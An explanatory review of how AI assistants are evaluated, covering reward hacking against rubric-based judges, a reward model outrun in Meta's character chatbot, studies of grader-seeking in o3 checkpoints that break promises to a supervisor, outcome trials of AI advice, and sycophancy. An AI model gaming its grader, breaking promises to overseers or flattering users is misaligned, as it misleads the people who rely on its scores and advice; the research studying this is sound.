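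Suppose two duties matter equally to the seventy-year-old woman whose new tablets make her dizzy. The assistant should explain the drug's side effects, which the rubric covers, and notice her remark that she halves her tablets to save money, which the rubric does not cover. If w = 1 for both duties, r = 1 for the side effects, and λ = 0.5, the assistant gives the side effects a weight of 1 and the remark a weight of 0.5.

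Suppose the assistant has 100 units of effort, and the quality of each duty is the square root of the effort it gets, so that returns diminish. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives each duty a quality of 7.1. With the distorted weights, the assistant spends 80 units on the side effects and 20 on the remark. Quality rises by 26% on the side effects and falls by 37% on the remark, so total quality falls by 5% even though the score rises. If λ is 0.9, the split becomes 99 and 1, and total quality falls by 23% while the score again rises.

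Retesting would correct the inflated score of an assistant that won by luck, but it wouldn't expose this problem. The assistant has become better at explaining side effects, so it will do well on new questions with the same kind of rubric. To detect the problem, an evaluator has to measure something the rubric leaves out.

Wang and Huang present their result as inevitable, and it is under their assumptions. But the theorem compares the assistant with the best possible use of the same effort, not with the assistant before training, so training on an incomplete rubric can still leave users better off than no training. They also assume that duties only compete. If learning more pharmacology helps an assistant both explain side effects and see why half a tablet is a problem, training on the measured duty will also improve the unmeasured one. Wang and Huang offer no experiment showing how often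 duties compete in practice.

One proposed way to predict where the damage will occur is to divide the weight the assistant gives each duty by the weight that duty deserves. Duties with a ratio above 1 get too much effort, and unmeasured duties have the lowest ratio. The method predicts sycophancy if a reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and padding if it gives higher scores to longer answers. A developer can calculate how strongly its reward model responds to each feature, but it needs experts or users to supply the true weights, and people disagree about those.

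Connecting an assistant to other software adds to the duties that go unmeasured. With 10 tools, such as a calendar, a bank account or a medical record, there are 45 pairs that might interact badly, and with 20 tools there are 190. If an evaluation team adds checks in proportion to the number of tools, those checks will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

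Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's errors and a rubric's gaps affect a model in training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in another. They repeated both runs on science questions.

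A panel of three leading models from different companies also graded some of the replies, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited another 10.3%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 92.1% and 4.8%.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. At each check, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

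In the medical run with the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65%. By the end, about two-thirds of the model's apparent gains were things the panel did not find in its replies. In science, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. The judge's scores climbed throughout, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Versions of Qwen with two and four times as many parameters behaved much like the small one in the medical run with the weak judge.

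Because the rate is a share, it would rise if the model ran out of honest improvements while the number of false credits stayed constant. HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, gives separate evidence of harm. The weak-judge model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong-judge model was still improving when training ended.

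The judges' mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge gave full credit to a reply that supplied only some of them. For example, a criterion might require both a warning about stopping the tablets suddenly and advice to ring the pharmacist today, and the judge would give full credit for the warning alone. In 35%, the judge credited something that the reply implied but never stated. In 29%, it credited a reply that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Whichever judge a developer uses, splitting each compound criterion into single ones could prevent some of these mistakes.

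### Training against a rubric with gaps

A better judge does not fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare replies from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they worked without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated the replies on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This looks like the multitask model in practice, because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things a reply should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts and warnings that belong in an answer about blood-pressure tablets is much easier than listing every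 way the answer could mislead. During training, replies became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the training judge, so human readers might be less bothered by the length or more impressed by the completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each condition and did not test whether changing the rubric's balance would remove the problem.

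A rubric can also be wrong, especially when another model writes it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that require a definite answer the supplied evidence does not support. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection, and only very uncertain evidence on death and worsening illness. A model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials showed that the drug never works. A second model, tasked with getting the highest possible score, answered 0.0% and received 100 out of 100. An honest reply, which explained that the documents contained no such probability, received 36.

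Across 150 tasks, the second model exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. These figures depend heavily on how the answers are checked. For one set of 45 rubrics, Qin and colleagues kept every answer and score the same and changed only the setup of the model that decided whether an answer was unsupported. The exploitation rate was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup. The second model could also read each rubric before answering, whereas a model in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The study therefore shows what a deliberate search can find, but doesn't measure how often training would find it.

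### A reward model that outran its users

Meta has reported a similar failure in a product with millions of users, so the problem is not confined to small experimental models, which might be unusually easy to spoil. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The case shows how a reward model's scores can stop reflecting the result its developer wants. Meta wanted to increase engagement, so the case does not show whether users were better or worse off.

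Before releasing a version, Meta gave the new and old models the same prompts and counted how often its reward models scored the new model's reply higher. This share, the *win rate*, was between 50% and 65% for most successful versions. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from real users, which looked like the largest improvement so far. But on prompts from Meta's internal testers, its win rate was 43.7%, so the previous version's replies scored higher more often.

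Meta then ran a one-week experiment in which it randomly assigned some users to version 12 and others to the old version. Engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the product, rose by only 0.05%. Engagement depth, the amount of use per active user, fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led version 12 to produce responses for which the reward model's scores were unreliable.

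Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions, which suggests it had learned a superficial habit that raised its score from the reward model. But emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which succeeded, so emojis alone cannot explain the failure. The gap between the two win rates was a more useful warning because it was visible before release and did not require anyone to guess which habit to look for.

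### Models that learn what the grader wants

In all these cases, a model could have picked up habits that happened to score well. A more capable model might instead learn that it is being graded, predict what the grader will reward, and act on that prediction. As long as the grader rewards treating users well, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about its users, so both get the same score.

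Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

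Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. For a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise nearly 90% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behavior. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

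The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's, because in preliminary tests, when Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference, the models inferred that the other parties probably wanted the same thing. A model that follows the grader because it infers that users want the same thing may still be trying to serve those users.

The pattern also appeared in choices between harmless styles of computer code. When the documents said that the grader preferred one style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another, the saved versions increasingly chose the grader's style as training went on. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds a second honesty test, on falsifying regulatory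 reports, with a similar result. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

Nobody has yet shown this for health or relationship advice. Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks, where training pressure is strong and the signs of a grader are easy to spot, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They also studied versions without the safety training that a released assistant receives. But they doubt that such training would reliably remove the tendency, because it might only teach the model what graders reward in a few more situations. An assistant with this tendency could score well on every test and still treat users badly where it expects no grader.

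### Remedies and how much they helped

Using a stronger judge had the clearest effect on the judge's own errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the exploitation rate stayed near 20% with the stronger judge but reached 65% with the weaker one. Overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. It still fell in both subjects because even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has. The obstacle to using a stronger judge is cost, since it has to grade every reply the model writes during training.

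*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs fewer resources. At each training step, it leaves a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward. It scores all replies to a given prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. A model trained on a fixed rubric can learn a template, such as a tidy bulleted summary that always earns the point for good organisation. Leaving out criteria at random is meant to make such templates a less reliable way to score, and answering the question well relatively more rewarding.

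They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give what they call the *gold score* on tests from outside the training data. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with half the criteria removed averaged a gold score of 57.4 late in training (steps 400 to 600), compared with 50.4 for the same model trained in the ordinary way. On the hard part of HealthBench, a medical test, the gain was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1. The smallest model gained nothing on the medical test with half the criteria removed, and removing 60% made the larger model slightly worse than ordinary training did.

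Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three will be missing only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them together, which improved the gold score further on both tests and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good replies from bad ones worsened the results, possibly because the model was already learning to exploit those criteria.

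Rubric Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary run's gold score peaked at 67.5 around step 200 and fell by more than 21 points by step 600. When Rubric Dropout removed half the criteria, the gold score peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4 points. A developer that stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have a much better model than one that used Rubric Dropout and kept training.

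Meta's remedy after version 12 was to limit each new version's win rate. Nie and colleagues now aim for 60% and treat anything above 65% as a sign of trouble. They also watch for large differences between the win rates on user prompts and internal prompts. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement started to grow again. This is weak evidence for the cap, because Meta derived it from one conspicuous failure and changed its training data and annotator instructions at the same time. The cap takes almost no effort to apply, but it limits only the size of each step, so a series of small steps in a bad direction would pass.

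Many developers similarly penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty is not enough if the reward has a heavy tail, because a model can collect enormous rewards from very rare replies while hardly changing on average. A score with an upper limit, such as a rubric total, rules out that extreme case, but the rubric experiments show that it does not prevent ordinary gaming.

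### Stopping at the right moment, and keeping a measure in reserve

A developer cannot tell from the training score when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge runs, that score was still at or near its highest point when training ended, long after the panel's score had peaked. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance either, because it depends on the gap between the score and what the developer wants, which no one can describe precisely. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how strongly they optimize. A more modest conclusion is that a developer should look for the turning point during training, using a held-out measure.

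Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected its replies, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same replies without the rubric. As training succeeds, seeing the rubric should make less difference. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score and correlated with it at 0.91 to 0.97. It is much cheaper than running three leading models at every check. But it tracks how well the model satisfies the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric omits.

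Stopping training at the peak of a held-out measure makes that measure somewhat less independent, because the developer is now selecting on it. Yang and colleagues checked their models every 20 steps, which gives 30 saved versions over 600 steps. If all 30 were equally good and each measurement had an independent error of one point, the highest-scoring version would still look about two points better than it was. The winner's score in a comparison between assistants is inflated for the same reason. A developer that wants to publish a figure should choose the stopping point with one held-out measure and take the figure from another that it has not yet used for any decision.

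The held-out measure also has to reward different kinds of things than the training score does. HealthBench uses physicians' rubrics and played no part in Mahmoud and colleagues' training, but like the training score, it mainly rewards things a reply should contain, which carry about three-quarters of its weight. In the medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last check, while the panel's judges, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's replies.

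## Choosing outcome measures and checking them

Users' outcomes after a conversation are about as different from a rubric score as a held-out measure can be. An assistant can earn points from a judge model by adding warnings about fall risks to its replies, but the warnings prevent falls only if users understand and act on them.

### What users take away from a conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost between the model and the user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. When GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ received the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition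 in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%.

The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 British adults. They randomly assigned some to work with one of the models and others to a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is roughly the difference between 33% and 47%.

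Some of the loss occurred when users gave the models information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and across all conversations the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. More was lost when users interpreted the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

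Tests without real users did not reveal this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. Simulated patients, played by another model, got better results than real people, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a similar gap outside medicine. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split £97 between oneself and a malaria charity, and it gave the charity everything in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to real people facing the same decision, the suggested donation averaged £36.70.

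Bean and colleagues studied participants who were not ill, using models from 2024. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One let users lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before settling on possible diagnoses. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, so an assistant that asks for more information can recover some of what users leave out. But the researchers scored only the checker's list of diagnoses, so the trial didn't test how much is lost when users interpret that list.

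### Name the benefit

An evaluator first has to decide what counts as having helped. For the woman whose new tablets make her dizzy, having helped could mean that she rang her pharmacist within two days, that she was on a suitable dose a month later, or that she had not fallen by the end of the year. An assistant could achieve one of these without the others.

People can follow advice without benefiting from it, and a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, separates the two outcomes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The treatment group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said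 they had followed the advice. A classifier trained on professionals' ratings checked every reply, and after a manual review the researchers judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. The system replaced these before participants saw them, so the trial shows the effects of filtered advice, although only 22 participants would have received a potentially harmful reply without the filter.

GPT-4o would have done very well if the institute had chosen compliance or safety as its outcome. But the researchers also combined several questionnaires into a single well-being score, and people who had received advice on a problem scored no higher at follow-up than people who had chatted about their hobbies.

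When an assistant gives financial advice, a badly chosen outcome measure can reward risky recommendations. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. People who saw the aggressive recommendation had higher expected returns and more risk, but there was no detectable difference in the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by the risk taken to earn it. An evaluator who used average returns as the outcome would have rated the aggressive advice better as long as the market didn't fall.

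Relationship advice is harder still to assess, because neither staying together nor separating is a benefit in itself. One workable approach is to ask users before the conversation what they hope will happen, and later whether it did. This works better for a man who wants to stop quarrelling about housework than for one who hasn't noticed his real problem.

### Choose when to measure

Immediately after the conversation, people in the institute's trial who had talked about a problem scored slightly lower on well-being, by 0.09, than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. An evaluator who measured only on the first day would have reported that advice from GPT-4o lowers well-being. Testing only the hobby conversations would have led them to report a benefit, which also faded over the following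 weeks.

Studies lose more participants when they wait longer to follow up. The institute kept about 95% of its sample over two to three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, reached 439 of its original 1,182 participants (37.1%) after about a year. The people who drop out may be the ones who did best or worst. A statistical correction, like the one the survey used, can allow for this, but it relies on assumptions about the people who weren't reached.

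How long to wait before measuring an outcome depends on how the advice is supposed to work. A phone call to a pharmacist happens within days or not at all, a change of dose takes weeks to settle, and falls are rare enough that an evaluator may need to count them over a year. Tutored students must also be tested without the AI, because with it they may produce better work without having learned anything. For this reason, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used assessments such as supervised exams on paper.

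### Find a comparison group

Dizziness from a new medication may fade whatever advice users get, so the share who feel better a month later is weak evidence of how good an assistant's advice was. The evaluator needs to know how similar people fared without the assistant, and "without the assistant" can mean several things.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, compared students who had a well-being app called Flourish with students on a waiting list for it. After six weeks, the app's users reported more positive feelings, more resilience and less loneliness. Some of the gain may come from taking part in the trial, because students knew whether they were getting something that was expected to help them. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the app, acknowledge this. The institute gave its control group a conversation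 with the same model for the same length of time, which removes most of that effect, and found no lasting benefit. The two results don't contradict each other, because a six-week programme might do more than one conversation.

A demanding comparison can make a product look ordinary. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, *One Click Away* found that maths practice with Khanmigo, an AI tutor, raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Students get a similar gain from the same practice website without the AI. *StudentBench* (2026) compared an AI tutor with both a weak alternative, no tutor, and a strong one, a human tutor. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, to one of the three groups. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

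Whatever the comparison, people must be assigned to groups at random. In the institute's trial, people who followed the advice had better well-being at follow-up than people who didn't. A company could advertise that difference, even though following advice about hobbies went with at least as large an improvement in the control group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the same problem with Goblins, an AI maths tutor in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been keener on maths.

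### When a random trial is still hard to read

Even when a study assigns an assistant at random, the assistant may not have caused a difference in outcomes between the groups. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add a study assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites in autumn 2025. The study included 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence.

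Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If these users accounted for the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15). That would put a typical user in the bottom 1% of the class, which is not credible. Either the assistant's presence affected students who never opened it, perhaps by changing how their instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. With only about 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could change the result a great deal.

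The trial across 19 universities found the opposite, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations among 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes. Instructors in that trial designed their own AI tools and adjusted them in response to students. At Maryland, most left the assistant in its default mode, which gives answers directly, and only two ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer. An outcome trial therefore evaluates a model together with how people set it up and introduced it, so the result may not carry over to a different setting.

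### Adjust for who the users are

People choose their own assistants, so comparisons between products on the market rarely involve randomly assigned users. An assistant popular with carers of elderly parents will have more falls in its outcome data than one popular with students. *Case-mix adjustment* is meant to correct for this by comparing the number of bad outcomes with the number expected for similar users.

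Suppose that in the general population, 10% of people over 65 who take several medicines fall in a given month, as do 2% of everyone else. Assistant A has 1,000 users, 500 of them in the high-risk group, so we would expect 50 + 10 = 60 falls. Its users had 54, which is 0.90 times the expected number. Assistant B also has 1,000 users, but only 100 are high-risk, so we would expect 10 + 18 = 28 falls. Its users had 35, which is 1.25 times the expected number. B has the lower raw rate, 3.5% compared with 5.4%, but A does better after adjusting for its users' higher risk.

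Adjustment creates a new way to game the measure. If B's developer reclassifies 100 ordinary users as high-risk, the expected number of falls rises to 36 and B's ratio drops to 0.97, even though nobody falls less often. American nursing homes could do the same with the diagnoses that excused antipsychotic drugs. The evaluator should therefore take risk factors from a source the developer does not control, or from questions that every user answers before the conversation starts. Factors that come out during the conversation are unsuitable even if nobody manipulates them, because an assistant that asks more questions will discover more risks, making its users appear sicker.

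Adjustment also cannot correct for things nobody recorded, such as how determined people are to get better. The people who followed advice in the institute's trial and the keen pupils in Arizona would probably still look better than the rest after an adjustment for age, sex and income.

### How many users a trial needs

Serious harm from advice is rare, so comparing assistants on it takes very large trials. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is seriously harmed, and a better assistant would halve that to 1 in 2,000. With 47,000 users in each group, an evaluator would expect 47 cases with the first assistant and 23.5 with the better one. Counts of rare events vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count, so the difference between these two counts has a standard deviation of √(47 + 23.5), or about 8.4. The expected difference of 23.5 is about 2.8 times that standard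 deviation.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. An expected difference of 2.8 leaves a margin of 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of reaching significance. This chance is the trial's *power*. For any two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

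| Improvement to detect | Users needed per group, at 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 900 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10,000 | 1,500,000 |

The institute's 2,302 participants were plenty for measuring average well-being, but if serious harm affected 1 in 1,000 people, only about two participants would experience it. Even if no participant had been seriously harmed, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 770. The trial therefore cannot show whether such conversations occasionally lead to serious harm.

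Real trials need more people than the formula suggests. If only 15% of the people with access use the assistant, as at Maryland, halving the harm among users lowers the rate in the whole group by 7.5%, and the number needed per group rises from 47,000 to about 2.7 million. Missing outcomes also raise the number needed. In Breda and colleagues' study, 1,228 of 13,917 participants, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. At that rate, an evaluator would have to enrol over 500,000 people per group to learn the outcomes of 47,000. The study found that age, sex and type of illness barely predicted who reported a diagnosis. But people who never saw a clinician had no diagnosis to report, and that includes anyone who didn't go because the symptom checker had wrongly reassured them.

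Assigning whole classes or clinics instead of individuals also raises the number of participants needed. Members of a group resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. At Maryland, m was about 79. If ρ were 0.1, the 2,379 students would have provided about as much information as 270 independent ones.

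Small trials also produce null results that are easy to read too much into. In a trial by Maier and colleagues, participants donated £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. The differences were not significant, but the results are compatible with ChatGPT changing donations by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with talking to nobody.

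An evaluator who can't recruit tens of thousands of people can instead measure a more common event that can lead to the harm. Missed doses, for example, are common enough for a trial of 1,800 people to detect a fall from 20% to 15%. But missed doses are again a proxy, so somebody has to show that preventing them prevents harm.

### Fix the definition in advance

By the end of a trial, the evaluator usually has several outcomes, dates and subgroups to choose from. If an assistant has no effect and the evaluator tests twelve unrelated outcomes, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers guard against this by *preregistering* the trial, which means publishing the main outcome, the date of measurement, the comparison and the analysis before they collect the data.

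Cachia and colleagues preregistered the Flourish trial. Six of their main well-being measures improved significantly compared with the waiting list, with p-values between 0.020 and 0.047, while depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings showed no significant change. None of the six would remain significant after the strictest correction for testing a dozen outcomes, although chance alone would seldom produce six significant results unless the measures were correlated, as mood measures tend to be. Readers can weigh this because the paper reports the outcomes that didn't improve significantly as well as those that did.

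The definition of a user is as flexible as the definition of a benefit, and a developer who can choose it after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one that makes the product look popular. Half of the 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, so by that threshold it looks unusually popular. Its usage looks ordinary by a more common recommendation for educational software, half an hour a week, which only 6% of the pupils met.

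### How an assistant's outcomes can be gamed

An assistant can improve its measured results by turning away hard cases, as nursing homes can by refusing frail applicants. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their medicines. Of the 900 with easy questions, 5% come to some harm, and of the 100 with hard questions, 30% do. The overall rate is 7.5%. If the assistant sends those 100 to a doctor and the developer counts only the people it advised, the rate drops to 5%, even if the 100 fare no better. Counting everyone who started a conversation fixes this, because sending people to a doctor then improves the rate only if it helps them. The evaluator should also publish the referral rate for easy and hard questions separately, because a rise in referrals shortly after the measure begins to have consequences is a warning that the assistant may be turning away hard cases to improve its results.

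A developer may also record a problem as resolved when the user stops writing. But a user may stop because she got a clear answer about her tablets or because she gave up and stopped taking them. An assistant that learns to end conversations on a confident, cheerful note could raise its resolution rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to contact a random sample of the people who stopped writing. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who replied no longer used chatbots, and a survey inside the app would have missed all of them. The researchers counted their later use as zero and checked that the results held when these people were excluded.

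Measuring too early favours whatever feels good at the time, including flattery. If a developer reports only same-day results, an evaluator should ask for a second measurement, taken some weeks later, to see how much of the effect remains.

Engagement is the easiest outcome for companies to collect, but more of it can mean that users are better or worse off. Pupils have to do some maths to learn any, so the number of problems solved in Arizona is at least a precondition for benefit. For personal advice, more engagement may mean less benefit. One short conversation and a call to her pharmacist would serve the woman with the dizziness best, but an assistant that kept her chatting every evening would score much higher on engagement. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being later, through less contact with other people. The study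 was observational, so lonelier people may have been on course for lower well-being anyway, but the finding is enough to rule out treating hours of use as evidence of help.

Finally, an assistant can learn the test, as the Texarkana contractors' pupils did. *StudentBench* showed its tutors each student's mistakes on the pre-lesson test but not the questions on the final test. An assistant that gives personal advice could learn a well-being questionnaire just as easily if its developer scored it on one, for instance by teaching users to describe their week in the questionnaire's terms. Changing the questionnaire occasionally and including facts such as whether a prescription was collected make this less rewarding.

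### The case for outcomes, and the reply to it

The strongest argument for measuring outcomes is that good conduct is supposed to help, and only outcomes can show whether it did. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes and suggests corrections, at the Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Researchers then ran a randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that decisions again improved, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly, which inspecting the decisions alone would not have shown.

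Defenders of inspection can reply that the trial could not have detected the benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for only about 2% of patients in either group. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to about 1.3%, and a lower chance after allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Most people with a minor infection recover whatever the clinician writes down, and two weeks is too short to measure the effect of better treatment on diabetes or blood pressure. Adjustment also changed the direction of the estimated effect. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower, with an interval that included no effect. The result rules out a large short-term benefit but does not settle whether reducing errors is worthwhile.

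For AI assistants, delay is an even more serious objection than noise. Bean and colleagues published results in February 2026 on models from 2024, which newer models had already overtaken. By the time a trial shows that an assistant's advice reduced falls over a year, users may have moved to a model three versions newer.

Developers can shorten the delay by running the comparison continuously. Each time they release a new version, they keep a small random group of users on the old one for some months and follow both groups. Meta already assigns users at random to measure engagement, and the same method could measure whether people rang their pharmacist. Rare harms would still take a long time to detect, and the comparison would not show how users would fare without an assistant. It also depends on the developer's cooperation, because nobody else can decide which version a user gets.

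## Asking users without rewarding flattery

A user can rate a reply within seconds, while an evaluator may wait a year to learn whether that user had a fall. But people like being agreed with, so an assistant can earn their approval without helping them.

User reports come in several forms. A *rating* is a verdict on a reply or conversation, usually an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A *choice* is a preference between two replies to the same message. In a *survey*, an evaluator selects people and asks them all the same questions. *Continued use* means the user keeps writing or comes back another day, and a *complaint* is the user's own account of what went wrong.

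These measures can conflict for a single user. The woman whose new tablets make her dizzy might give a thumbs-up because the reply was kind, and come back the next day because she was still dizzy. A month later she might complain that nobody had told her to ring her pharmacist.

### People rate flattery highly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 messages consisting of general requests for advice, accounts of quarrels, and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. 2,000 of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had ruled against the writer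 in all of them. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

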